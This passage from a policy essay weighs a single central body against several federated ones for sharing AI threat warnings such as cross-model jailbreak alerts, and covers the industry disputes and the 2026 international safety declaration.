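Other companies have objected to the plan or to the alliance behind it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules, but asks who writes them and who can take part. His question is reasonable, even though Cohere would probably gain from taking part. Hassabis' reason for industry funding is also good, since large-scale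 testing needs expensive computing and highly paid experts. Company funding would be easier to accept if outsiders held most of the votes.

In November 2026 Canada, France and four other countries signed an AI safety and security declaration with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised early warnings and that the signatories agreed to develop common technical standards. The United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed, and it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the promises.

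### One strong body or several?

Supporters of a single body can argue that it would respond faster and more consistently in an emergency. Suppose a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models appears on a Friday night. One operator with staff on duty could check it once and send the same warning to all ten. With four operators, some developers might not hear until Monday, and two might receive conflicting advice about how serious it was. Forty developers would also need only 40 legal agreements with a central body, compared with 780 if each pair had its own.

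Central coordination also saves scarce labour. A White House official told Gold that Gold Eagle should stop people from duplicating each other's work when they scan for and fix flaws. This matters a great deal to open-source software, which often relies on volunteers. AI can now find flaws faster than they can read the reports, and it would be worse if four operators each reported the same flaw.

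When a single body runs a shared list or registry, it is clear who is responsible. A person with a false entry about them knows where to complain, and legislators know whom to question when a warning doesn't go out. If several small operators shared the job, each might assume that another had sent the warning.

One argument for having several bodies is that a single central body would be subject to the government of the country that hosts it. The Eclipse Foundation points out that the export controls on Fable and Mythos made no exception for NATO allies. If the only exchange were in Washington, a similar order could cut off a French developer's access to warnings just when it needed them. A second exchange outside the United States would still be able to send those warnings.

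Competition also gives subscribers some power. If an operator becomes careless or starts to favour its founders, members can switch to another, whereas with a sole operator they can only complain. They can also compare the operators' entries to see whether one has started to behave oddly. Competition doesn't always require new bodies. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centres that industries already have. IT-ISAC is one of those centres and would benefit, but a bank would probably act faster on a warning from people it has worked with for years.

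The Eclipse Foundation's federation would keep the most sensitive data on neutral ground. One of its precedents is the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States started the agency, but it is based in Vienna and many countries govern it. The foundation acknowledges that some people consider nuclear governance a failure. Creating the agency also took years of diplomacy, a long delay for a system that has to handle new jailbreaks every week.

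Whether to use a central operator seems to depend on what the shared body does. A central operator makes sense for urgent warnings, because speed matters most and members can keep the warnings they have received if the operator closes. It is much riskier for a list used to decide who may use AI, since one mistake or one captured board could shut someone out everywhere. Those decisions are better left to separate companies, even if they exchange evidence in a common format.

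Developers may have to make this choice during a crisis. The Frontier Model Forum warns that today's arrangements will be hard to revise if a major incident forces people to decide under pressure. If the companies' authority opens in early 2027 and the government's centre is still under discussion, a crisis that year would probably lead to the authority taking on more work, whether or not it had outside oversight by then.
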